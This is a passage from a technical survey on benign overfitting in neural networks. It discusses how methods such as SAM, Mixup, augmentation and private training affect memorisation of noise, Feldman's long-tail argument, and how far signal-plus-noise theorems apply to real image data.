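Chen and colleagues also proved that SGD alone has the same threshold as full gradient descent, so for fixed n and σ the signal length ‖μ‖ must grow like d^(1/4). The proof for SGD took extra work because a batch may contain mostly flipped examples. With a SAM phase first, ‖μ‖ only has to exceed σ by logarithmic factors, for any d of at least order n².

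In the earlier case with n = 50, d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 2, the signal contributes about 0.02 on a new example after ordinary training and the stored noise about 0.07, so the network is often wrong. If an initial SAM phase had raised the signal's contribution to about 1, stored noise of that size would make almost no difference. This example only illustrates the mechanism. The theorem does not apply to a case this small, because its constants and logarithms are too large.

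SAM calculates two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. The distance τ also has to suit the data. In the theorem, τ is proportional to m√B/(σ√d), where B is the batch size, and the starting weights are proportional to 1/(σ√d). Both depend on the length of the noise vectors, which is known in the model but not for photographs, so in practice τ has to be found by trial.

The simulations by Chen and colleagues agreed with the theory for d between 1,000 and about 20,000 and signal lengths up to 10. They used only 20 training examples and no flipped labels, so they test whether SAM improves signal learning but not whether the network then fits wrong labels harmlessly. Huang and colleagues note that their own method needs no lower limit on ‖μ‖ relative to σ. But the two guarantees apply to different activations, and only the SAM guarantee covers flipped labels.

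### Making rare signals more common

When a class has several signals, only the examples that contain a signal push the network towards it. If a share s of the examples contains a particular signal, the boundary n·SNR^q = 1 for a single signal therefore becomes approximately

s·n·SNR^q = 1.

Shen and colleagues derived this boundary in their own notation for an activation that behaves like the q-th power of its input near zero. Suppose q = 3, n = 1,000 and the SNR is 0.2, and that 95% of the examples contain one signal and 5% the other. The left side is 7.6 for the common signal and 0.4 for the rare one. The network learns the common signal and uses noise to fit the 50 examples that contain the rare one.

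Shen and colleagues proved that when such a network first fits all its training data with a clear margin, it still gets nearly half of new rare-signal examples wrong. The theorem doesn't cover longer training, which might change this, but they expect little further progress because the gradients become small once all the examples are fitted.

Augmentation changes the share of examples that contain each signal. If a transformation turns each signal into the other, adding a transformed copy of every example gives 1,000 examples of each signal, and the left side of the condition becomes 8 for both. Each copy's noise is also transformed, and in the data model it is nearly perpendicular to the original noise, so it behaves like a new noise vector that only one example can push the network to learn. With K signals, augmentation makes the network learn all of them before it fits the noise, and its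 test error becomes very small.

Augmentation requires finding a suitable transformation without knowing the signals. Mirroring an image turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, but no simple flip or rotation turns a brown cow into a black one. Augmentation also helps linear models in fewer cases than nonlinear networks, because linear models start to fit rare examples through their noise only at a much lower SNR.

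Three experiments by Shen and colleagues test the idea more broadly:

- They added a fixed row of random pixels to some CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, higher up for cats than for dogs. Shifting the row by up to two pixels in each epoch improved accuracy on images without it, even when the rows for the two classes never overlapped. The shift made the misleading row harder to learn and left the rest of the image unchanged.
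- They replaced part of the CIFAR-10 training set with altered copies of the remaining images. As long as at least half of the 50,000 images were originals, a copy was almost as useful as a new image.
- On artificial data, adding more examples of an already common signal often failed to improve accuracy on a balanced test set, and sometimes reduced it.

The first result goes beyond the theorem, because many training images share the row, unlike a noise vector in the model.

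### Mixing examples together

Mixup replaces pairs of training examples with weighted averages of their inputs and labels, so it can be used without knowing the signals. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, analysed mixup on patch data in which each class has a common signal v and a rare signal v′. They used the squared activation φ(z) = z².

With this activation, a patch moves a neuron in proportion to how well the neuron is already aligned with it. Ordinary training soon aligns a neuron with the common signal v. Its alignment with the rare signal v′ starts out tiny and grows slowly, while alignment with the noise in the rare examples grows faster. Mixup creates patches such as λv + (1 − λ)v′, where λ is the weight of the first example. A neuron aligned with v responds strongly to such a patch, and the resulting update also moves it towards v′.

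If a share s of the data contains a rare signal, ordinary training has a test error of at least s/2.01, while Mixup at some point in training reaches an error close to zero. The absolute gain is small under the theorem's assumptions, which set s at about n^(−3/4). With n = 10,000, only about ten examples contain a rare signal, and ordinary training might lose as little as 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The theorem also requires d to grow faster than n⁶. In a simulation well outside these conditions, with n = 300, d = 2,000 and 10% rare examples, Mixup still learned the rare signal much better than ordinary training did.

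In the proof, Mixup's benefit comes early in training. Once a neuron has learned some of v′, training on unmixed examples doesn't undo it, and the common signal grows faster without the mixing. Zou and colleagues therefore suggest turning Mixup off partway through training. On CIFAR-10, they trained four networks for 200 epochs with standard augmentation and a penalty on large weights. In all four, turning Mixup off at epoch 150 gave higher test accuracy than keeping it on.

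Zou and colleagues also tried Mixup with different weights for inputs and labels, in one case chosen independently at random, and the network gained about as much accuracy as when both had the same weights. Mixup is usually explained as making the network behave linearly between training points, but this can't be the whole explanation, because it would require the same weights for both.

Cutout blanks out part of an image, while CutMix replaces that part with a piece of another image and mixes the labels in proportion. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) compares both with ordinary training on data whose signals vary in rarity and whose noise varies in strength. Cutout sometimes removes the patch with the strongest noise, so the network must fit the example from the remaining patches and can learn signals that are too rare for ordinary training. CutMix can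 learn even rarer signals. It leads the network to learn all the signals and noise vectors about equally, so ρ remains substantial, but it still has the highest test accuracy of the three methods. A method can therefore succeed by raising γ for rare signals without keeping ρ small.

### Private training

Differentially private training adds a random vector to the gradient at each step to hide the contribution of any single example. Two papers from 2025 reach different conclusions about whether this discourages memorisation. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* identifies a task on which ordinary gradient descent predicts poorly and the private version predicts well, if the SNR is not too small. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* finds that private training needs a higher SNR than ordinary training to learn the signal, and that it also fits the noise wherever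 ordinary training does.

A short calculation suggests why the effect could go either way. If the added vector has independent entries of scale s, it changes a neuron's inner product with the signal by about s‖μ‖ and with a training noise vector by about sσ√d, which is 1/SNR times as much. At an SNR of 0.04, the disturbance to ρ is 25 times the disturbance to γ, which could interfere with memorisation. But the added vector also changes the neuron's inner product with every new noise vector by about sσ√d, which adds random errors to predictions on new data. Stronger privacy requires a larger s, so the signal coefficient must grow larger to outweigh those errors.

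## Can fitting the noise in individual examples improve accuracy on new data?

Fitting an example's noise can improve accuracy on new data if new examples share some of that noise. In the basic model they never do, because each noise vector is independent of the label and of every other noise vector, so fitting the noise there cannot improve accuracy and may reduce it.

This seems to conflict with Feldman's argument that learners must memorise rare examples to reach the best accuracy. It also seems to conflict with an experiment in which Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images from training sets and saw accuracy fall. The theorems on benign overfitting do not resolve the conflict because, as Feldman points out, they show only that interpolation can be harmless, not why it would be useful.

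### Why a learner has to memorise rare examples

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The argument then runs as follows:

- A learner cannot reliably predict the label of a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.
- A training set of n examples contains just one example from some subpopulations. Call such an example a singleton.
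- If a singleton's subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, learning its label lowers the test error by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing.
- One example doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is, so the learner has to fit both kinds of singleton to benefit from the useful ones.

Since the other training examples do not predict a singleton's label, fitting it means memorising it in the leave-one-out sense.

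In one of Feldman's examples, n = 1,000 and half of all data comes from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand each, while the other half comes from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million each. A training set then contains about 184 singletons of the first kind and 500 of the second. If there are two classes and the subpopulations' labels are unrelated, a learner that ignores all singletons has to guess on 18.4% of new data that it could otherwise have classified, which lowers its accuracy by about nine percentage points. Fitting the 500 very rare singletons raises accuracy by only about 0.025 points, but the learner can't tell them apart from the other 184.

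In general, each singleton that the learner gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates this increase for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten classes, guessing on the singletons adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or seven percentage points, to the lowest possible error of about 15%.

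The loss in accuracy almost disappears if no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far such necessity results extend to typical datasets.

The argument also applies when some labels are wrong, provided that a singleton's recorded label is still more likely to be right than any other label. If a mislabelled example comes from a well-represented subpopulation, a learner can infer the correct label from the other examples, so fitting the wrong one is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy on new data. In the basic signal-plus-noise model, each class is one large group with a common signal, so every subpopulation is well represented and the model's theorems do not contradict Feldman's.

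For continuous data, Feldman must also assume that fitting a training point changes the predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman proves this for large-margin linear classifiers when examples from the same subpopulation have a substantial inner product and examples from different subpopulations are nearly perpendicular. A dimension of order n², up to logarithmic factors, is enough. Noise in the basic model does not satisfy the assumption, because a new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to every stored one.

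Memorised features can also be useful in new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied linear regression on examples that each contain a few of many possible features. If the value to predict is 5 and an example's common features account for 3, its one rare feature must contribute 2, so a single example is enough to learn it. They proved that the shortest best-fitting weight vector recovers most of the rare features in the training data and so predicts well on combinations absent from that data. They also trained networks to add the values of three images, including handwritten characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that fitted the training data and processed the three images separately could handle new pairs of these characters. Networks with a strong penalty on large weights did much worse,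 as did networks that processed all three images as one input.

### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on real images. When they removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with a leave-one-out score of at least 0.3, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. Memorised images were therefore more useful than average, but most of the drop came from having less data.

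A more specific prediction is that some memorised training images greatly affect whether the network classifies particular test images correctly. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training image on a test image as the drop in the chance of classifying the test image correctly when the training image is left out of the training set. They searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a leave-one-out score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

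| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one influential training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then trained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Averaged over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so removing the training images barely affected accuracy on the other test images.

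Some of these pairs are artifacts of how people collected the images. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were lower, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking subjects from different sets of photographs. In both cases the network fitted details of a training image that reappeared in a test image.

The leave-one-out score can't identify the useful images in advance. According to *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, useless and mislabelled examples score just as high as rare examples that help with a test image.

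### Noise that differs between classes

In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen changed the patch model so that fitted noise could be useful. Their model has several classes, and all labels are correct. Each class k has its own signal μₖ and noise covariance Σₖ, a matrix that describes how strongly the noise varies in each direction. The network has m ReLU neurons for each class, averages their responses to get the class's output, and predicts the class with the largest output.

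Let T(k, j) be the average squared inner product between a noise vector from class k and an independent one from class j, which equals the trace of ΣₖΣⱼ. If class k has nₖ training examples, the noise correlation ratio is

Γ(k, j) = nₖ·T(k, k) / (nⱼ·T(k, j)).

The ratio compares how strongly a new noise vector from class k overlaps with the stored noise of class k and with that of class j. If all classes have the same noise and the same number of examples, the ratio is 1.

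Xu and Chen prove that gradient descent makes the training loss as small as desired, and that the test error depends on the signal and on this ratio:

- **Strong signal.** If nₖ²‖μₖ‖⁴ is a large enough multiple of nⱼ·T(k, j) for every other class j, the error on class k is at most the sum over j of exp(−c·nₖ²‖μₖ‖⁴/(nⱼ·T(k, j))) for some constant c. With isotropic noise and equal classes, this is the basic threshold, which compares n‖μ‖⁴ with σ⁴d.
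- **Distinctive noise.** If Γ(k, j) is above some constant for every other class, the error on "long-tailed" examples of class k is at most the sum over j of exp(−c·L²·Γ(k, j)). The number L measures how strongly an example's noise activates the neurons of its own class.
- **Neither.** If both the signal and the ratio are too small, the error on class k is at least some positive constant, so overfitting is harmful.

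The second part is new. It allows the network to use the noise in some examples to classify them correctly, even when the signal is too weak to help.

### A worked example

Suppose two classes have 50 training examples each. The noise of each class has variance 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the classes share 100 of these dimensions. Then T(1, 1) = 1,000 and T(1, 2) = 100, so Γ = 10.

As before, every noise coefficient ρ is 1. A new noise vector from class 1 has an inner product of magnitude about 32 with each stored vector of its own class and about 10 with each stored vector of class 2. Dividing by the squared length of 1,000 and adding 50 such terms with random signs gives a typical total of 0.22 for class 1 and 0.07 for class 2. The new vector therefore affects the neurons of its own class about 3.2 (√10) times as strongly as those of class 2.

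A linear rule could not use this difference, because ξ and −ξ are equally likely and the total can have either sign. ReLU neurons can use it because they output zero for negative inputs, and different neurons store different combinations of the training noise. Xu and Chen prove that at least a tenth of a class's neurons almost always respond to a new noise vector from that class. These responses tend to be larger in the class whose noise the example shares.

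Suppose the noise in a new example contributes 0.22 to the output of its own class (L = 1). The noise causes a wrong prediction only if it contributes more than 0.22 to the other class, which requires a fluctuation of 3.2 standard deviations. If the contributions are Gaussian, the probability of this is about 0.08%. If the classes shared all 1,000 dimensions, Γ would be 1 and the probability would be about 16%.

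The same calculation shows why enlarging one class can reduce accuracy on another. If class 2 grows from 50 to 200 examples, its stored noise contributes about 0.14 on a new class 1 example instead of 0.07. The ratio for class 1 falls to 2.5, and the probability of an error rises to about 6%. Xu and Chen use this to explain why Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that discarding majority-group examples can reduce errors on a minority. However, their theorem shows only that the upper bound on the error rises. If both classes grow equally, Γ doesn't change, so more data strengthens the signal but doesn't increase the benefit from stored noise.

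These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. With noise in 1,000 dimensions, the theorem's conditions would allow at most a handful of training examples. They also require at least ten times as many neurons per class as training examples.

### Experiments and a score that needs no training

Xu and Chen tested the theorem on artificial data with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and a network with m = 100. With 100 examples per class, accuracy rose with both the signal strength and Γ. When Γ was high, accuracy was close to the best possible even with almost no signal. When they increased the number of examples in every class together, accuracy improved if the network relied on the signal but stayed about the same if it relied on the noise, as the theorem predicts.

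They also derived a score for how much a real training image contributes to T(k, k). They estimated the covariance matrix of the image's class with and without the image, summed the squared entries of each matrix, and subtracted the second sum from the first. Computing this score requires no trained network, whereas the leave-one-out score requires thousands. The highest-scoring images were scrawled digits in MNIST and hard-to-classify objects in CIFAR-10. Removing high-scoring images reduced test accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones.

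This supports the theory only weakly, because many theories predict that unusual images are more useful than near-repetitions of typical ones. The score also measures something different from rarity in Feldman's sense. In a large class, removing an image x (measured from the class average) changes the sum by about 2/nₖ times the difference between xᵀΣₖx and T(k, k). The score is therefore highest for images far out along directions in which the class already varies a lot. An image that is unusual in a direction of its own, like a singleton, may score low.

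The theorem also does not reproduce the pairs that Feldman and Zhang found, in which accuracy on a test image depends on a single training image. Within each class, all examples draw their noise from the same distribution, so the model contains no rare subpopulations. The benefit comes from the stored noise of the whole class, and removing one of 50 examples would barely change it. The theorem can still explain why fitting noise might help in general.

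### Has the model simply gained a second signal?

Noise that depends on the class carries information about the class. In the worked example, 900 of the 1,000 noise dimensions of class 1 never occur in class 2. Anyone who knew these 900 dimensions could identify the class from the noise patch alone, without error. One could therefore say the network does well because it has learned a second signal.

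The objection is largely right, and the artificial data illustrate it. Xu and Chen raised Γ by increasing the noise in a single direction. If this direction differs between classes and the remaining noise is the same for all classes, a ratio of 1,400 requires a variance of about 800 in that direction, compared with 0.25 in each of the others. The "noise" is then mostly one fixed direction per class with a random sign and strength. This resembles the XOR data, where ReLU networks also learn signals that no linear rule can use.

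The best reply is that the network learns about the noise's covariance by fitting individual examples. The noise in every class averages to zero, so it contains no direction like μ that pushes the weights the same way in every example. The network therefore learns about the covariance from the noise vectors it stores. Cao, Kou and their colleagues call the size of this stored noise the degree of noise memorisation. The basic model assumes that whatever is specific to one example is useless for all others. That need not hold for photographs, since one bird's markings are specific to its picture but may resemble those of other birds.

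I find this reply convincing, but it applies only when new examples share some of the stored noise.

### Which examples count as long-tailed?

The definition of "long-tailed" is also a problem. An example counts as long-tailed if its noise has an unusually large inner product with the summed weights of the active neurons for its true class. The definition doesn't include how rare that kind of example is. It also depends on the trained network and the true class, so it partly selects examples that the network will get right.

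The same selection would make useless noise look helpful. Suppose the two classes share all 1,000 noise dimensions, so the noise carries no information about the class. If we keep only new examples whose noise contributes at least twice the typical amount to the correct class, the noise contributes more to the other class in only about 2% of cases, entirely because of how we chose the examples.

Xu and Chen reply that definitions based on a trained model are common, and cite Feldman and Zhang's scores. But Feldman and Zhang also measured accuracy on the whole test set after removing training images, which avoids this kind of selection. Xu and Chen's own simulations are a better defence, because accuracy on all test examples still rose with Γ when there was almost no signal. The benefit is therefore real in this model, although the theorem proves it only for a selected group.

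Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, study differentially private training on the same kind of data. They identify the long-tailed examples with a network trained without privacy, then measure the errors of privately trained networks on them. Private training weakens the stored noise, and the error on these examples is higher than on the data as a whole. Using different networks for the two steps partly separates the definition of a long-tailed example from the result, which is better than using one network for both. But two networks trained on the same examples would store much of the same noise. Defining long-tailed examples from the data alone would remove this problem.

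### When fitting noise stops a network from learning the signal

Fitting noise can also do harm indirectly. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of classifying cows and camels when most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. In the paper's artificial data, the background agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The animal always indicates the label, but the network learns it more slowly than the background.

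Without example-specific noise, the network first learns the background, which fits 90% of the training examples. It has to learn the animal to fit the other 10%, and it then predicts well on new data. If each example also has its own noise vector, the network uses that noise to fit the 10%, so the training loss reaches zero without the network having to learn the animal. Bayat and colleagues prove for a linear model that predictions on new examples then follow the background, which makes them wrong half the time on the test data.

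Ordinary training misses rare signals in a similar way, and Mixup addresses this problem. In both cases, the stored noise may hardly affect predictions on new data, but fitting it keeps the network from learning signals it would otherwise have learned.

### Prior information sets the threshold

Whether a learner should fit its training data closely also depends on what is known in advance. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) makes this precise for linear regression with at least as many weights as training examples. Each recorded value is a linear function of the input plus a random error with variance v. The true weights come from a known probability distribution, the prior, which represents the information available before the recorded values are seen.

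V is the average variance of the true, error-free values under the prior. J is the prior's Fisher information, which measures how sharply its probability density changes between nearby sets of values. V is always at least 1/J, and the two are equal only if the prior makes the true values independent Gaussians of equal variance.

The best possible predictor has an average squared training error between

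v²/(V + v) and v²/(1/J + v).

Cheng and Barber also prove that any method whose training error differs from that of the best predictor must predict less well. This gives two thresholds:

- If v is at most 1/J, any method with a training error above J·v² predicts worse than the best one. When v is far below 1/J, this limit is only a small fraction of v, so the learner has to fit even the random errors closely.
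- If v is at least V, any method with a training error below v − V predicts worse than the best one, so fitting the errors too closely does harm.

Between the thresholds, the best training error as a fraction of v follows no simple rule and can both rise and fall as v increases.

For example, suppose the prior is Gaussian with no preferred direction and there are ten times as many weights as examples. Then V is about 1 and 1/J is about 0.9. With v = 0.01, the best training error is about 0.0001, or 1% of v, so the best predictor reproduces nearly all of each random error. With v = 100, the best training error is about 99, or 99% of v, so the best predictor reproduces hardly any of each random error.

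If the learner knows that nearly all the true weights are close to zero, 1/J is much smaller, and close fitting is necessary only when the errors are tiny. Feldman similarly argues that a learner should memorise a label that is probably correct and cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. However, Cheng and Barber's result concerns regression with a known prior and has not been extended to neural networks. It also does not favour exact interpolation, since the best training error is above zero whenever the recorded values contain errors.

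## How far do the results apply to real data and to other networks?

The signal-plus-noise theorems do not cover networks trained on standard image datasets, because real data are far from meeting the theorems' condition on dimension. Several of the model's predictions still hold for other kinds of network, at least in the direction of the effect. Experiments from 2026 on data with some wrong labels support part of the theory but give conflicting results on whether a network fits the correct or the wrong labels first.

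### Too many images for the number of pixels

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. A d of n² would mean 2.5 billion numbers per image. With d = 3,072, the condition d ≥ n² allows at most 55 training images, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof of Karhadkar and colleagues requires only d of order n, but CIFAR-10 does not meet that condition either, because d is 6% of n. Keeping only two classes of 5,000 images each raises the ratio to 31%.

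The shortfall undermines the mechanism as well as the proofs. If the images were isotropic Gaussian vectors, the cosine between two of them would typically be 0.018, and the absolute cosines between one image and the other 49,999 would add up to about 720, where the proofs require a total below 1. Random signs would cancel much of this, but the stored noise of the other images would still typically contribute √(n/d), or about 4, on a training image, compared with 1 from the image's own noise. A network that stored one noise vector per image, as in the theorems, would therefore fail to fit many of the flipped labels. Real networks can fit wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so they must do so at least partly in another way.

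### Counting learned features instead

A network can compute many features from each image, so perhaps d should count those features rather than the pixels. The proof of Frei and colleagues suggests one such count, the number of trained weights. They compare the gradients of the output with respect to these weights across examples, and each example's gradient has one entry per trained weight.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The network has about 14.4 million weights, or 288 per image. The number of weights is well above n, but n² is about 170 times larger.

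More weights don't always make the gradients for two inputs closer to perpendicular. In a wide two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights, about half of the neurons are active on any one input, and about a quarter are active on both of two nearly perpendicular inputs. The cosine between the two gradients is then about half the cosine between the inputs, and adding more neurons doesn't reduce it further.

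Training may separate the examples better than random weights do. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) tracked the matrix of inner products between gradients while a network learned. The change in this matrix peaked at 4.8 times its original size and settled at 2.4 times, so overlaps measured at the start don't reliably predict those at the end. Kubo and colleagues found that correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class came to activate the deeper layers differently. But they compared group averages, whereas near-orthogonality concerns every pair of examples. The last hidden layer also has only 512 neurons, too few for 50,000 activation vectors to be nearly perpendicular.

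Counting learned features is therefore reasonable, but little direct evidence supports it. In their review of theories from statistical physics, Huang and Deng describe the effects of finite width and finite data as the main open area of research beyond idealised limits.

### What patches of real images look like

In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) sampled ten million 3 × 3 patches from the CIFAR-10 training images to study the inputs that a convolutional filter receives. Each patch contains 27 numbers, but three directions account for 90% of the variance. For whole images, it takes more than 100 of the 3,072 directions to account for the same share.

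Real image patches are far from Gaussian noise with equal spread in every direction. For isotropic noise in 27 dimensions, the typical cosine between two patches would be about 0.19. If three directions hold 90% of the variance, the typical cosine is at least √(3 × 0.3²), or about 0.52. A filter that moves towards one such patch changes its response to a large share of the others, so it can hardly store anything specific to one image. New images also contain similar patches, so real data is closer to the models where examples share noise than to the basic model.

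Whether a network interpolates can depend on both its architecture and the data. Liang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 images, some of which had been randomly mislabelled. A fully connected network fitted the wrong labels, but a convolutional network of the same width did not, and the convolutional network's error on new data stayed much lower. When they gave a convolutional network random patches drawn uniformly from a sphere, it quickly fitted the wrong labels.

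They explain this through the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature. Gradient descent with step length η usually settles where the sharpness is close to 2/η, which was 10 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. If patches lie on a sphere, a flat cut can separate any one of them from all the others, so one ReLU neuron with a suitable bias can respond to that patch alone. Such a neuron adds almost nothing to the sharpness because it is active on so little of the data. Liang and colleagues prove that if each example with a nonzero label has a patch that can be separated in this way, a network with at most n neurons can fit every label with a sharpness close to 1 when n is large. Typical patches of real images, however, lie deep inside the cloud of patches, where any cut that includes one also includes many others.

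High-dimensional Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length, so they also lie close to a sphere. The patch model therefore assumes the kind of patch that is easiest to memorise.

These measurements are of raw pixels in very small patches. The noise patch in the theorems might instead represent half an image or a patch of features computed by earlier layers. In ResNet-50, a standard deep network, a 3 × 3 filter receives up to 512 features at each position, or 4,608 numbers in total. Liang and colleagues discuss the geometry of such patches of learned features but do not measure it.

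### Signals, starting weights, output layers and batches

Real classes rarely have a single signal direction. Theorems for data with several signals, such as XOR data, relax the single-direction assumption, but researchers still choose the signals. Nobody can measure ‖μ‖ for photographs and check whether n‖μ‖⁴ exceeds σ⁴d. Researchers can only change one quantity, such as the amount of added noise, and check whether accuracy moves in the predicted direction.

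The starting weights are much smaller in the theorems than in practice. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) requires a starting scale of at most order √n/(σd). With n = 50, d = 10,000, σ = 1 and the constant set to 1, the limit is about 0.0007. A common default for ReLU networks, √(2/d), is 0.014, 20 times that limit. At the default scale, a neuron's starting inner product with a noise vector is typically about 1.4. This is more than training adds in the theorems' standard example, so the random starting weights would no longer be negligible.

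Most of the theorems also fix the output weights. Yuan and colleagues cite Shang and colleagues (2024), who studied two-layer networks in which both layers learn and found that the starting values of the output weights affect how well the network generalises. Fixing these weights can therefore affect the results as well as simplify the proofs.

Full-batch training seems to matter less, since Chen and colleagues proved the same threshold for stochastic gradient descent. Litman and Guo also study random batches, measuring training time T as the number of steps times η. Along a direction that carries real signal, a test prediction moves by an amount proportional to T. Along a direction that reflects only chance patterns in the sample, it moves by at most order T/√n + √(ηT/b), where b is the batch size. For T = 100, n = 50,000, η = 0.001 and b = 512, with constants set to 1, the two terms are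 about 0.45 and 0.01, compared with 100 for the signal. The batch term only adds to the bound and gets smaller as batches grow. The bound therefore suggests that small batches do little harm, but it does not show that random batches suppress memorisation, which is how Litman and Guo present them.

### Would a linear classifier do just as well?

A sceptic can object that most versions of the model do not require a neural network, because linear classifiers also fit flipped labels and predict well under nearly the same conditions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues showed that a trained leaky ReLU network classifies every input as some linear rule would. If a linear rule succeeds on the same data for the same reason, we can't learn what is special about deep networks from the network's success.

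The objection is correct, and the theorems do not cover depth, but the model was built to isolate one mechanism, which is how gradient descent can store individual examples without worsening predictions on others. Linear classifiers share that mechanism, which makes it easier to study and no less real. The model also yields testable predictions. For example, randomly flipping labels during training should help more as images become noisier, and the results of the VGG-16 experiment matched this prediction.

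In some versions of the model, networks can do better than linear rules. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), each input has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. Each class has an easy signal, which always appears with the same sign, and a hard signal ν, which appears as ν or −ν with equal probability. A linear convolutional classifier can learn the easy signals, but it is wrong exactly half the time on examples that contain only hard ones, as every linear rule is on XOR data. A ReLU network with two neurons per class can classify everything correctly by using one neuron for each sign of the hard signal.

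### Learning from a weaker teacher

Oh and colleagues used this gap to study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model outperforms the weaker model that labelled its training data. The teacher is the linear classifier and the student is the ReLU network. Almost all of the teacher's mistakes are on examples with only hard signals, and it mislabels half of those. On examples with both kinds of signal, the teacher uses the easy signal to label them correctly, and the student can learn the hard signal from those examples.

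When n is small enough for each example's noise to dominate training, the student fits all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. Let s be the share of examples with both kinds of signal. If s²n‖ν‖⁴ is a large enough multiple of σ⁴d, the student's test error is close to zero. If s²n‖ν‖⁴ is below a smaller multiple of σ⁴d, the student gets at least 12% of the hard-only examples wrong. This is the threshold of Kou and colleagues with sn examples in place of n and an extra factor of s.

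With more data, the student learns the signals before it fits the noise. Early in training, it predicts the true label on every training example, even where the teacher was wrong, and its test error is close to zero. Oh and colleagues prove this for the case when training stops early. In their simulations, further training made the student worse. By that stage, the correctly labelled examples have little influence, and the wrongly labelled hard examples push the student away from the hard signals.

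They simulated all three outcomes with d = 2,000, σ = 0.1, ‖ν‖ = 0.35 and s = 0.3. The teacher's accuracy was 85.1%.

| Student's training examples | s²n‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d) | Student's test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0.5 | Stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ends above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Almost perfect early on, then falls |

This pattern was weaker in a test on altered MNIST digits. Oh and colleagues darkened some digits to make them hard, surrounded every digit with random pixels and joined the images in pairs. With 500 examples, the student was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 examples, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The direction fits the theory, but accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between the five runs, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 points could be chance.

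### Reusing trained weights

Yuan and colleagues studied parameter transfer, where a network for a new task inherits some of its neurons from a network trained on an earlier task. The signal is u + v₁ in the first task and u + v₂ in the second, so the tasks share only u. The inherited neurons carry over what they learned about u, but also noise stored from the first task.

Suppose the tasks have n₁ and n₂ examples and the same noise scale σ, and the new network inherits a fraction α of its neurons. Up to a constant, the exponent in the bound on the test error is

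(α²n₁²‖u‖⁴ + n₂²‖u + v₂‖⁴) / (σ⁴d·(α²n₁ + n₂)).

The numerator measures the signal from both tasks, and the denominator measures the stored noise. If u = 0, inheritance adds nothing to the numerator but still enlarges the denominator. With n₁ = 1,000, n₂ = 100 and α = 0.5, the last bracket grows from 100 to 350, so the exponent is 3.5 times smaller than without transfer. More data in the first task then shrinks the exponent further. If u is strong, the first term grows with n₁² and transfer helps.

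Simulations showed both effects, including a loss of accuracy at u = 0, although the settings used were well outside the theorem's conditions. In one setting, the first task had n₁ = 1,000 examples and d was 2,000, far below n₁² = 1,000,000.

On real images, Yuan and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on some classes of CIFAR-10 and transferred weights to a 34-layer network for two other classes. Accuracy was 90.8% without transfer, 94.2% when the first task had twice as much data as the second, and 97.2% when it had four times as much. However, they enlarged the first task by adding classes, so the gain may come from more varied images rather than a larger n₁. They tested the theory's more surprising prediction, that transfer can do harm, only on artificial data.

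### Transformers

*Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a small vision transformer trained on similar patch data. A transformer treats patches as tokens, and its attention layer averages them with weights that depend on their content. In this data, one token contains the signal and the rest contain noise. Training adjusts how the network weights the tokens and how it uses their average, but the final output weights stay fixed.

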